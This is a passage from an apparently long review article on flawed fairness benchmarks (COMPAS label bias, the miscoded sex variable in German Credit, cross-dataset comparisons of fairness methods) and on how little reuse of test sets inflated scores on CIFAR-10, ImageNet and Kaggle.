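| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
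|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders with a new arrest whom the tool rates high risk | 280 of 400 (70%) | 175 of 250 (70%) |
| Reoffenders whom police never catch and the tool rates high risk | 20 of 100 (20%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |
| All reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk | 300 of 500 (60%) | 225 of 500 (45%) |

The data record only new arrests, and the true positive rates calculated from them are equal for the two groups. But among all people who reoffend, whether or not they are arrested, 60% in one group are rated high-risk, compared with 45% in the other. A stricter fairness constraint on the same labels would not reveal this difference.

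Equal opportunity is also an odd criterion for COMPAS. In lending, it equalizes the chance that a good borrower gets a loan. In COMPAS, the positive prediction is a high-risk rating, so the criterion equalizes the chance that a recidivist is rated high-risk. It doesn't limit the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica complained about. Bao and colleagues report that one of them had seen several manuscripts as a reviewer that treated a high-risk rating as the desirable outcome because the dataset codes it as positive.

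Since nobody can observe the missing crimes, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova asked how many it would take to change the conclusions. To keep the calculation simple, they assumed that police had caught every Black reoffender and missed some white ones. If the missed reoffenders made up 12% of white defendants, both groups would reoffend at the same rate. The gaps in error rates could remain even then, because the base-rate equation still allows the groups' PPVs or false negative rates to differ. With ProPublica's counts, the study's formulas put the actual false positive rate for white defendants between 5% and 29%, depending on which people police had missed, compared with 45% for Black defendants.

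The evidence that COMPAS is calibrated is also fragile. If the data missed as few as 20 reoffenders among the 2,454 white defendants, and all 20 had a score of 8, COMPAS would fail a standard calibration test. With a limit on how many could share one score, it would take 30. These are worst cases and do not establish that COMPAS is miscalibrated.

In the same study, researchers trained two models on COMPAS with methods designed to satisfy equal opportunity and compared them with an ordinary logistic regression and the COMPAS score itself. No pattern of missed reoffenders, up to 20% of white defendants, could make the true error rates equal for the logistic regression or the COMPAS score, but some patterns above 8% could for the two fairness methods. A method that reduces a disparity on biased labels may therefore also reduce the real one, although the benchmark score does not show by how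 much.

### Whether to keep using it

Bao and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using COMPAS as a generic example for demonstrating new fairness methods. They argue that comparing algorithms on these data is misleading and that readers may mistake the results for findings about criminal justice. They do not object to research on risk assessment itself, though they prefer that it involve people who know the courts. They also blame the publishing system, in which authors sometimes have less than a week to answer reviewers who want another experiment. A free table with demographic columns is the quickest way to supply one. Bao and colleagues suggest that reviewers who want an experiment only as a formality ask for a well-designed simulation instead.

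A simulation has a large advantage here because the researcher knows who really reoffended. The researcher can hide some of those crimes, train a model on the rest and check the result against the truth. But as with any synthetic data, the researcher could hide the crimes in a pattern that suits the method.

The main argument for keeping COMPAS is that a court really used these scores, and the public has an interest in how they performed. Fabris and colleagues credit the dataset with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness but doubt its value as an all-purpose benchmark. The argument is a good one for research on the scores or the defendants. For example, *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) uses the data to study racial disparities in how long people go before a new arrest. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tests whether the scores predict a new arrest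 any better than they predict that a defendant is under 25. The argument is much weaker for using COMPAS to show that a new algorithm works. Even *Beyond Incompatibility*, which kept COMPAS for that purpose, includes a caveat that the dataset has no reliable ground truth.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) uses Barenstein's corrected dataset of 6,216 rows and accepts that arrests are a biased measure of crime. It argues that the accuracy a model gives up under a fairness constraint is not a real loss to society, because that accuracy was measured against a biased outcome.

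Their results support a narrower conclusion. When they imposed demographic parity, the number of Black defendants wrongly rated high risk fell from 63 to 2, and the number of Black recidivists rated low risk rose from 107 to 250. For other defendants, wrong high-risk ratings fell from 27 to 1 and missed recidivists rose from 124 to 171. A model produces numbers like these when it rates almost everyone low risk, which satisfies demographic parity trivially, as always answering "no" does on Adult. Label bias makes the harm from missing recidivists uncertain, but it does not show that the harm is zero, because an arrest is still some evidence of a crime.

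*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, still describes the label as the ground truth about who reoffended. To remove bias from the data, the researchers sampled defendants evenly by sex, race and outcome, then changed some people's protected attributes to create a synthetic table with equal base rates. Equal base rates remove the conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates, but that conflict is a large part of what makes real decisions about defendants difficult. Every outcome in the new table still comes from an arrest record.

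A study can replace the COMPAS dataset and still use arrests as the label. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026), which has language models argue over juvenile cases in a simulated courtroom, uses a nationally representative survey of Americans born between 1980 and 1984, a far broader population than the defendants of one Florida county. The outcome to predict is still whether a young offender will be arrested again within three years.

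## German Credit: a sex variable that cannot be recovered

German Credit has a better label than COMPAS, because a bank knows whether a borrower paid on time. The problem with German Credit is the sex variable, which many papers use as a protected attribute.

The 1,000 rows describe loans that a bank in southern Germany, most likely Hypo Bank, made between 1973 and 1975. Fabris and colleagues traced the data's first known use to Walter Häußler's doctoral research in the late 1970s. The label is "good" if the borrower paid every instalment on time, and "bad" for anything from a late payment to default.

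A bank clerk had already approved every borrower in the data, so rejected applicants are missing. Bad loans are also heavily overrepresented. They make up 30% of the rows but only about 5% of the loans in the original sources, according to Szepannek and Lübke's *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* (2021).

That difference can reverse a lending decision. Users of the dataset are supposed to treat approving a bad customer as five times as costly as rejecting a good one, according to its original download page, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994). On the sample, approving everyone costs 1,500 units and rejecting everyone costs 700. If 5% of 1,000 loans were bad, approving everyone would cost 250 and rejecting everyone 950.

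### One code for two sexes

The dataset stores most answers as codes, so users need a code table to interpret them. In 2019 Ulrike Grömping used older German sources to show that much of UCI's code table was wrong. Her report, *South German Credit Data: Correcting a Widely Used Data Set*, led to changes in 11 of the 20 features. UCI released the corrected version that November as a separate dataset.

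One of the 11 features combines sex and marital status. The counts below come from percentages in an older German code table, the University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*.

| Code | Label on the 1994 page | Corrected label | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male: divorced or separated | Male: divorced or separated | 50 |
| 2 | Female: divorced, separated or married | Female: divorced, separated or married; **or** male: single | 310 (106 women, 204 men) |
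| 3 | Male: single | Male: married or widowed | 548 |
| 4 | Male: married or widowed | Female: single | 92 |
| 5 | Female: single | Not used | 0 |

The old labels should have looked suspicious, because they implied that more than half of the 1,000 borrowers were single men and none were single women.

The correct labels do not restore the sex variable. The German table gives the total number of women and men with code 2, but the data do not show which of these borrowers are women. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) page therefore says that sex "cannot be recovered". It adds that widowed women are hard to place because no female category in the code table includes them.

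Barenstein could correct the COMPAS file by removing 998 people, but the same approach does not work for German Credit. Dropping everyone with code 2 would leave 92 single women and 598 men, none of them single. Any difference between the two groups could come from marital status as easily as from sex.

### How the mistake changes a measured gap

Researchers who follow the old labels count everyone with code 2 as a woman and everyone else as a man. Two-thirds of their "women" are then men, and nearly half of the real women are in the "male" group. The German table's totals show what this does to the rate of bad loans:

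| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Bad loans, old labels | 109 of 310 (35.2%) | 191 of 690 (27.7%) |
| Bad loans, German code table | 59 of 198 (29.8%) | 241 of 802 (30.0%) |

The old labels create a gap of 7.5 percentage points, but the real gap is about a quarter of a point. The "female" group looks risky mainly because it contains the single men, 37% of whom had bad loans. Most of the "male" group are married or widowed men, 27% of whom had bad loans.

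The mistake can also hide a real disparity. Suppose a model approves 60% of the women who would repay and 80% of the men, whatever their marital status. The "female" group contains 72 good borrowers who are women and 129 who are men, so its measured true positive rate is (0.6 × 72 + 0.8 × 129) / 201, or 72.8%. The "male" group contains 432 good borrowers who are men and 67 who are women, so its measured rate is 77.3%, and the measured gap is 4.5 points instead of the real 20.

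An intervention could then remove the measured gap and barely change the real one. If it raised the approval rate for good borrowers in the "female" group by 4.5 percentage points, for women and men alike, the measured rates would be equal, and a paper would report that the method had achieved equal opportunity. The true positive rate would still be about 62% for all women and 81% for all men, a gap of nearly 19 points.

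### What the errors leave intact

A researcher who only wants to know which classifier is more accurate on these 1,000 rows can ignore most of the errors, because a learning algorithm makes the same predictions whatever people call the codes.

Comparisons by age also remain valid, because the age column holds real ages. *FairContrast* (2025) compares younger and older borrowers, split at 25. However, the sample's excess of bad loans exaggerates the difference in base rates. In the sample, 42% of borrowers aged 25 or under had bad loans, compared with 27% of older borrowers. Reweighting the sample so that 5% of all loans are bad changes those figures to about 8% and 4%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to about four, and a perfect predictor's violation of demographic parity shrinks by the same amount.

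Under the old labels, an explanation of a model's decisions can be wrong even when it describes the model's arithmetic correctly. The safest borrowers, with only 12% bad loans, had at least 200 Deutsche Marks in an account or had received their salary there for at least a year. The old labels describe them as having no checking account, so an explanation based on those labels would give a loan applicant false advice.

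The old labels also reverse the code for foreign workers. They make 963 of the 1,000 borrowers foreign, when only 37 were. Four of those 37 had bad loans (11%), compared with 296 of the other 963 (31%). With the labels reversed, foreign workers appear almost three times as likely as everyone else to have a bad loan, when they were about a third as likely. The size of a measured gap stays the same, but a researcher who adjusted a model to help foreign workers would be helping everyone else instead.

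Four other columns look like quantities but contain codes for ranges. In the column for instalments as a percentage of income, a 4 means less than 20% and a 1 means at least 35%. Anyone who reads these codes as quantities will think the borrowers with the smallest repayment burden have the largest.

Even the corrected table is puzzling, because it implies that 44% of people who owned real estate had bad loans, compared with 21% of people with no known property. Szepannek and Lübke saw the same pattern in their training data, found no plausible business reason for it, and dropped the column. Under the old labels, owners had the lower rate of bad loans, which looked more sensible. Perhaps clerks accepted weaker applications from owners, but nobody can check this without the rejected applications.

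### Too few people to measure a gap

A version of German Credit with perfect records of sex would still be too small for many fairness comparisons. As an illustration, suppose a researcher tests a model on 300 of the 1,000 borrowers. With the old labels, the test set would contain about 60 good borrowers in the "female" group and 150 in the "male" group. Suppose the model approves 70% of the first and 80% of the second. The standard error of the 10-point gap is

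√(0.7 × 0.3 / 60 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 150) ≈ 0.068, or 6.8 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 points, in each direction, so it runs from −3 to 23. The test cannot distinguish a serious disparity from none, and it is very unlikely to show that one intervention leaves a gap of four points and another a gap of six. With the correct labels, the interval would be even wider, because only about 42 of the good borrowers in the test set would be women.

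Narrowing the interval to three points in each direction would take about 5,800 test borrowers, nearly six times as many as the whole dataset contains. Cross-validation, which uses each row for testing once, would narrow the interval to about seven points in each direction at best. The problem is worse for foreign workers, because a test set of 300 would include about 11 of them, ten of whom repaid. Changing the decision for one of those ten would move the group's true positive rate by ten points.

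The experiment by Szepannek and Lübke shows how much uncertainty a 300-person test set leaves. They removed the sex variable as unusable and replaced it with an invented one, linked to the state of a borrower's checking account. They compared an ordinary credit-scoring model with versions adjusted for fairness, using the Gini coefficient, which in credit scoring runs from 0 for a random ranking of borrowers to 1 for a perfect one. The ordinary model scored 0.554, with a 95% interval from 0.437 to 0.667. The adjusted models scored between 0.491 and 0.563, all within that interval. Because the models ranked the same people, the differences between them are probably more certain than the interval suggests, but they are still weak evidence for the study's conclusion that fairness often reduces accuracy only slightly.

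### Papers that kept using sex

Fabris and colleagues listed eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that used the sex variable from German Credit after Grömping's report, by research groups led by He, Yang, Baharlouei, Lohaus, Martinez, Wang, Perrone and Sharma. Some of them may have been under way before the report appeared, though this is less likely for the later papers.

*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) repeated the mistake by splitting the combined column into separate variables for sex and marital status. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) did much the same and reported 310 women, 109 of them in default, exactly the numbers the old labels produce. In 2025, *APFEx* used both sex and foreign-worker status as protected attributes. So did *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, although it is about testing for unfairness when groups differ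 in size.

At least three papers from 2026 also use the variable. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) describes how it sorted the categories by sex and counts "female single" among the women, although no row has that label. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) justifies its use of the sex variable by citing the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and German equal-treatment law. Those are good reasons to study sex discrimination in lending, but the data on sex is still missing from German Credit.

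The third, *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), uses German Credit in both of the ways that the coding errors spoil. It examines whether explanations of credit decisions are consistent between groups, with gender as the protected attribute. Four of the seven German Credit features it treats as legitimate financial information are the columns whose numbers are codes for ranges. The paper also tests its method on three other datasets, so its conclusions do not depend on German Credit alone.

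Publishing the correction was not enough to change practice, partly because UCI put the corrected version on a new page and left the old page online. In August 2026 the old page still had the wrong code table, with no correction notice and no link to the new release. Researchers who follow an earlier paper's reference to the 1994 data will probably never see the correction.

Software also spreads the error. IBM's toolkit AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) labels people with code 2 as female and those with codes 1, 3 and 4 as male, and it uses sex as a protected attribute by default. Its documentation still listed sex without a warning in June 2026. The R package fairmodels supplies a *Modified German Credit data dataset* with a male/female column, so its users don't see the combined variable, which might have made them suspicious.

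The R package rchallenge now supplies a version with Grömping's corrections, and the *South German Credit Data* in another R package, liver, keeps sex and marital status together in one column. But researchers who switch to the corrected data can no longer compare their results by sex with earlier papers. They also lose the 7.5-point gap in bad loans that a fairness intervention could try to reduce. Code that uses the old labels runs without an error message and produces a plausible disparity, so the experiment itself doesn't reveal the mistake.

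## Fairness methods tested on many datasets

The flaws in Adult, COMPAS and German Credit would matter less if fairness methods behaved the same way on other data. Several research groups have run the same methods on many datasets. Their results show how often the methods reduce disparities at all, and whether the methods rank in the same order on new data, which is called ranking stability.

### Seven methods on 44 datasets

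In October 2025, *Bias Begins with Data* introduced FairGround, a collection of 44 tables that range from 118 rows to 3.2 million. The researchers made 136 scenarios by combining each table with its protected attributes, alone or in pairs such as sex and age. In every scenario they trained seven fairness interventions (two pre-processing, four in-processing and one post-processing) and an ordinary logistic regression on five random splits of the data, for a total of 5,440 models.

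They then compared each intervention's scores with those of the logistic regression. On a scale from 0 to 1, many interventions changed the scores by 0.01 or less, which is practically no effect. Interventions with larger effects often improved fairness but reduced predictive performance.

Three methods tended to do well, but their rankings varied considerably between scenarios, and no method was consistently best. One re-encodes the data to hide each person's group, one searches through many reweighted models, and one trains a model against a second model that predicts the group. The re-encoding method sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

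On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit alone, three of the seven methods never came first on the equalized odds measure. (The formula printed in the paper compares only true positive rates, so it measures equal opportunity.) In the full collection of 44 datasets, every method came first at least once. This is partly because more datasets give each method more chances to come first, including by luck. But six of the seven came first at least once on just five datasets that the researchers had chosen for variety. Someone who tested only on the usual three could have discarded a method that works best on other datasets.

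To explain these differences, the researchers trained models to predict each intervention's effect from statistics about the dataset. On average, the most informative statistic was how well the other features predict the protected attribute, plausibly because a method has more to undo if occupation and marital status reveal a person's sex. Differences in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others. A good result on Adult may therefore partly reflect how easy it is to guess someone's sex from Adult's other columns.

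FairGround's 44 datasets come from only 22 sources, three of them synthetic, because it counts versions of a dataset separately. It includes ten Folktables tables, four versions of Bank Marketing, four of German Credit and three of COMPAS. Other studies have a similar problem. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) describes its experiment as large-scale and evaluates eight methods on 44 tasks, but the tasks come from five datasets.

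Nearly 60% of FairGround's datasets are from the United States. The German ones are all versions of German Credit, and the Portuguese ones are either Bank Marketing or school grades. No country in Africa or Latin America has a dataset of its own. FairGround can show that a method's rank changes between datasets, but it offers little evidence about how methods perform in most of the world.

### Comparing methods on equal terms

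Testing on more datasets does not help if the comparison is unfair. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, André Cruz and Moritz Hardt re-examined the simplest post-processing method, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group. Hundreds of papers had claimed to improve on this method, but Cruz and Hardt identified two errors that can make such improvements look real.

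Suppose a paper compares a new in-processing method that uses boosted trees with post-processing applied to a logistic regression. The new method is 80% accurate and leaves a five-point gap between the groups' error rates, while post-processing is 77% accurate and leaves no gap. The three-point difference in accuracy may come from the boosted trees, which are often more accurate than logistic regression even without a fairness constraint. The new method also met a looser fairness requirement, and post-processing could have been more accurate too if it had been allowed a five-point gap.

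Cruz and Hardt removed both confounders with a procedure built around what they call unprocessing:

1. They trained 1,000 models for each task, using 20 combinations of a learning algorithm and a fairness intervention (or none), with 50 random settings of each.
2. They unprocessed every model. A model gives each person a score and predicts "yes" above some threshold. Using data held back from training, they chose new thresholds for each group to make the predictions as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This undoes the effect of a fairness constraint on the decisions and shows how good the underlying scores are.
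3. They selected the one model that was most accurate after unprocessing.
4. They post-processed that model, choosing thresholds to maximize accuracy while keeping the violation of equalized odds below a limit. The violation is the largest gap between any two groups in either the true positive or the false positive rate. They repeated this for a series of limits 0.01 apart.
5. They compared the results with all 1,000 original models on separate test data.

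They did this for the five Folktables tasks with four racial groups, for the same tasks with only Black and white people, and for MEPS, a US survey of medical care. In total, this covered 11 tasks from six datasets and 11,000 models. On every task, the single post-processed model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error.

An earlier theorem by Hardt and colleagues gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It shows that if a model's scores are close to the best the features allow, setting a separate threshold for each group on those scores is close to the best way to equalize error rates. Other researchers have constructed cases where post-processing does worse, but none turned up in these experiments. Cruz and Hardt note that such cases may be more likely on small datasets, where scores tend to be further from the best possible. Their smallest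 dataset, MEPS, has about 49,000 rows and gave the least certain results.

On three of the five main tasks, the model with the most accurate scores did come from one of the more complex methods, a fairness intervention. However, all the winners used boosted trees, and 250 of the 300 boosted-tree models were trained with an intervention and only 50 without, so the interventions had five times as many chances to win.

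In-processing is the most common type of fairness intervention in the literature, and these results suggest that many of its reported gains came from a better base model or a looser constraint. This is an inference, since Cruz and Hardt tested only five interventions, partly because few others have usable code, and looked only at tabular data and equalized odds. Group thresholds also require knowing each person's group when making a decision, and a lender or employer may not have that information or may not be allowed to use it. Methods that need it only during training are therefore still useful, even if they are less accurate.

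### Why the rankings can still be unstable

Cruz and Hardt found a stable winner and FairGround did not, but they measured different things. FairGround's experiment ranked methods much as they come in a toolkit. The pre-processing and post-processing methods used logistic regression, the in-processing methods used their own models, and each method stopped at whatever level of fairness it reached. Both of Cruz and Hardt's confounders were therefore present, and their effect can vary by dataset. Logistic regression is also a poor starting point. On the two tasks that Cruz and Hardt show in most detail, no model built on it came near the best trade-offs.

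If several methods are within 0.01 of each other, a new random split can also reorder them without any real change in quality. This is more likely on small tables. Some of FairGround's have only a few hundred rows, whereas Cruz and Hardt used tables with tens of thousands to millions.

So it can be true both that no packaged method performs best in every case and that an accurate model with well-chosen thresholds is hard to beat on large tabular datasets. Running the unprocessing procedure on FairGround's smaller datasets would show whether the second claim holds there too.

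The best method also depends on what the user needs. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten methods under different definitions of the groups, the fairness criterion and the output. One comparison used the Folktables task about public health insurance. It measured violations of demographic parity separately for several attributes, such as sex and race, and set a strict limit on the largest violation. Only two methods met the limit. Cruz and Hardt's tool kept 77.5% accuracy, close to the 78.8% of an unconstrained model, while the other method's accuracy fell to about 50%.

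But the same tool did badly when Defrance and colleagues judged the methods by their scores. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It was 81% for the unconstrained model and below 70% for the tool, which is designed to output decisions. So a bank that automates approvals would choose a different method from a court that shows a score to a judge.

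### When a failure comes from the measurement

A method may seem to fail on a new dataset only because of how the researcher tested it. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) ran eight evaluations of a widely used version of group thresholds, from the toolkit Fairlearn. The data covered criminal justice, income, law school, two kinds of lending, health care and education, and two of the evaluations used the same law school data. The thresholds, which were meant to achieve demographic parity, reduced the demographic parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had started above 20 percentage points, and increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had started below 5.

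Narla traced all five failures among the large gaps to the measurement, although they look like evidence that the method does not carry over to new data. Narla also traced another failure, in the health data, to the measurement. The table shows four of these six cases, with gaps in percentage points.

| Data and model | Gap before and after, first test | Gap before and after, corrected test | Correction |
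|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | 38.5 → 18.7 | Leave out groups with fewer than 30 test records |
| Folktables, boosted trees | 30.2 → 37.3 | 30.2 → 7.8 | Leave out groups with fewer than 30 test records |
| Student grades, random forest | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.5 → 0.7 | Choose thresholds on held-out data |
| MEPS, random forest | 8.9 → 25.3 | 8.6 → 3.7 | Choose thresholds on held-out data |

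The COMPAS test set contained one Native American defendant and seven Asian defendants. A group of one can only have a positive prediction rate of 0% or 100%, so it can easily produce the largest gap between groups, however the method treats everyone else.

The random forests failed for a different reason. They had almost memorized their training data, so their scores for people in that data were far more confident than their scores for anyone new. Thresholds chosen on the training data then worked badly on the test data. Cruz and Hardt avoided this by choosing thresholds on data held out from training.

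There is only weak evidence that the method does harm where gaps are already small. A gap near zero can't fall much, so random variation alone will often increase it. One of the three increases was from 1.8 to 1.9 points, and the other two came from the same set of farm loans.

Leaving out small groups makes the measurement more stable, but the results then exclude the people in those groups, and researchers already leave them out too readily. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson and colleagues found 59 papers that used COMPAS and gave enough detail to show how they had handled race. Only one kept all six racial categories, while 38 discarded people from some groups and 20 merged groups. Of the 59 papers, 53 compared just two groups. FairGround's experiment also merged groups into a majority and a minority, because some of the methods accept only two groups.

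Simson and colleagues suggest reporting the uncertainty for small groups instead of removing those groups. That is better practice, but no statistic based on a single defendant can be very informative, and only more data would help.

Poor documentation makes it difficult to check whether a result carries over. In half of the 262 prediction experiments that Simson and colleagues examined, readers had to guess which features the model used or could not work it out. In 16%, they could not tell what the model was predicting. Source code was available for 39% of all 280 experiments. Undocumented choices can matter a great deal. When the researchers repeated their Bank Marketing comparison with algorithms designed for fairness, the rankings again depended on how they had processed the data.

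### Medical images

Medical imaging is a useful check because it has its own datasets and a clear practical purpose. For *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained more than 7,000 models on ten datasets of X-rays, scans and photographs of skin and eyes. They compared ordinary training with ten methods meant to make diagnosis equally good for patients of different ages, sexes, races or skin types. No method was significantly better than ordinary training, whether tested on images from the source it was developed on or from another source.

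Zong and colleagues measured the AUROC of the worst-performing group and the gap in AUROC between groups. A group's AUROC does not depend on the decision threshold, so their study tested whether fairness methods improve the scores a model assigns. Cruz and Hardt tested whether the methods lead to better decisions once the thresholds are set well. In both studies, training methods designed for fairness added little. Zong and colleagues could have missed small benefits, though, because four of their ten medical datasets have fewer than 500 images.

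The rule for choosing the final model made more difference. Training produces many candidate models, and researchers can select the one with the best overall performance or the one that does best for the worst-off group. Zong and colleagues found that this choice can considerably affect results for the worst-off group, and that earlier papers used different rules or did not state one. Researchers could therefore credit a method with an improvement that came from the selection rule.

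Direct evidence also suggests that conclusions from tabular data may not hold for images. Zietlow and colleagues, cited by Zong and colleagues, found that fairness methods in large image models typically equalized performance by making it worse for the better-off group, and often for both groups, which a hospital would have no reason to want. *FairMedFM* (2024) has since extended such comparisons to 17 medical datasets and 20 foundation models (large models pre-trained for many uses).

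### What better data would have fixed

Much of the damage described so far came from weak experimental practice. Unequal base models, unequal constraints, thresholds chosen on training data and unstated selection rules can produce misleading results on any dataset. If the field had replaced Adult with 20 better tabular datasets in 2016 and changed nothing else, papers could still have reported false improvements over post-processing. Cruz and Hardt did not test the usual three datasets, so their study cannot show how much the choice of data added to the problem.

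Other failures come from the data. None of the 36 datasets that Simson and colleagues examined records religion, although every anti-discrimination law and charter they reviewed protects it. Three datasets describe disability or health conditions, but no paper used that information as a protected attribute. Even a careful experiment on these data cannot show whether a method reduces discrimination against Muslims or disabled people.

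A large, recent dataset can also be a poor test. When Cruz and Hardt included only Black and white people, ordinary models for the Folktables tasks on employment and moving house violated equalized odds by less than 0.01. An intervention has almost nothing to correct on these tasks, so any method will look fair.

Biased labels can make even a careful comparison on many datasets misleading. Defrance and colleagues checked for this with a dataset of 856 school students that has two sets of labels: the students' actual results, and guesses about those results by people who had read their profiles. They trained models on the guesses, which they assumed to be more biased. Fairer models were less accurate when judged against the guesses, the familiar trade-off, but more accurate when judged against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results,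 so anyone choosing methods from a benchmark that had only the guesses would have chosen the wrong ones. This is one small dataset, and few others have a second set of labels.

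## Image benchmarks: what heavy reuse did and did not damage

Image classification is a good test of how much harm comes from reuse alone, because researchers have used two of its benchmarks heavily. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 10,000 set aside for testing. The version of ImageNet that most papers use has 1,000 classes with roughly 1,000 training pictures each, and researchers usually test on another 50,000 pictures. For about a decade, researchers designed models, scored them on these same test pictures and used the scores to decide what to try next.

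### Why reuse should have been harmful

Statistical theory gives good reason to worry. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compare two situations. If someone fixes k models before seeing any scores and tests them on n items, each measured accuracy should be within about √(log k / n) of the model's accuracy on the whole population. If the choice of models depends on earlier scores, the error can grow to about √(k / n). For 1,000 models and the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, that gives:

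- Models fixed in advance: √(6.9 / 10,000) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points.
- Models chosen in response to scores: √(1,000 / 10,000) ≈ 0.32, or 32 points.

Both formulas leave out constant factors, so they give only the rough size of the error. Still, an error near 32 points would make a benchmark useless.

An invented example shows how the larger error arises. Suppose the test is to predict 10,000 coin flips, and a researcher submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. The best list will score about 51.6% by luck. Now the researcher reverses every list that scored below 50% and predicts each flip by a majority vote of all 1,000 lists. Each list is only about 0.4 points better than chance on these flips, but the small advantages add up, and the vote scores about 60%. It would be right half the time on new coin flips. Researchers don't do this on purpose, but Mania and colleagues point out that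 it resembles the common practice of combining models that scored well.

### New pictures for old benchmarks

To find out whether this had happened, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested existing models on new pictures in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extended the experiment to ImageNet and to more models.

They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 pictures from the same larger collection, and two of the researchers labelled them, as students had done for the originals. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the originals. They used pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals and paid crowdworkers to check them under the original instructions.

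Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed, as these examples show:

| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 → 31 |
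| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 → 14 |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 → 1 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |

The best ImageNet model lost two places, but the model that took first place also scored 72.2% after rounding.

The drop could have had three causes: bad luck in drawing the new sample, harder pictures, or models tuned to the old pictures. With 10,000 new pictures, luck explains about one point in either direction. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. The newer ones tended to lose less accuracy on the new pictures. Tuning should have had the opposite effect, because the newer models came after more rounds of trial and error on the same test pictures, which should have inflated their old scores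 the most. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was about 1.11 times its old accuracy, minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old pictures went with a gain of about 1.11 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding gain was 1.69 points.

The new pictures therefore seem to have been harder. When the researchers used only the easiest pictures they had collected for ImageNet, the models almost regained their original accuracy. But this argument is indirect, and harder pictures also spread out scores that had bunched up near 100%, which could hide a small amount of tuning, especially on CIFAR-10.

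### Evidence from 120 contests

Kaggle, a website that hosts contests to build the best predictive model, avoids most of that ambiguity. It divides each contest's test set into a public and a private part, usually at random. Contestants see their public score after every submission, but the private scores, which Kaggle reveals at the end, decide the winner. Since both parts normally come from the same source, public scores that are consistently higher than private ones suggest that contestants have tuned their models to the public part.

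*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private leaderboard scores in 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. The scores usually matched closely, even in a contest with 35,000 submissions. The top 10% of submissions showed more signs of tuning to the public score, but the effect was typically less than one percentage point.

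The contests with large gaps had other problems. One did not split its data randomly, one had a public test set of 90 examples, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples. Neither ProPublica's COMPAS file nor German Credit has that many rows in total.

Individual contestants can still overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest about detecting the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth. The top scores were close, so a small loss of accuracy could drop a team several places. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle contests, uses the private rankings because entries sometimes overfit the public ones.

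### Why the damage was small

One reason is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures, whereas models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would match on 62%. If the test pictures suit one model, they probably suit similar models too, so testing another similar model adds little chance of a fluke. ImageNet's size also helps, since its 50,000 test pictures are enough to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 models to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, provided researchers fix the models in advance. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold.

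Researchers may also use less of the feedback than the theory allows. The coin-flip trick needs the score of every failed attempt, but a researcher who only notices new records learns much less about the test set. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt turned this idea into a leaderboard that changes the published best score only when an entry clearly beats it. They ran 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest through it, and the rankings were very close to Kaggle's.

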